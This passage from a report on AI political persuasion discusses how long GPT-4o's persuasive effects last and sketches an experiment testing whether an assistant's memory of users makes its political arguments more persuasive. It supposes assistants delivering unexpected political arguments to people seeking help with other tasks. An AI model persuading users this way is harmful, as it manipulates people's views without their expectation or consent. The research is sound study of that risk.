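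Another difference is that participants usually had a single short conversation, while people consult an assistant for months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The effects of repeated conversations could therefore add up, or people could get used to the arguments and stop being persuaded by them. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, whereas people may not expect a political argument from an assistant that is helping them with something else.

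A direct test would use people's real accounts, with their consent. One group would receive arguments from an assistant with access to its memory of them, a second from the same assistant with only their survey answers, and a third from the assistant with neither. A fourth group could get arguments based on another user's memory, to check that any gain came from information about the right person and not just from having more material. The main obstacle is sample size, because at the precision of the largest GPT-4o test, comparing just two groups would take about 43,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points.
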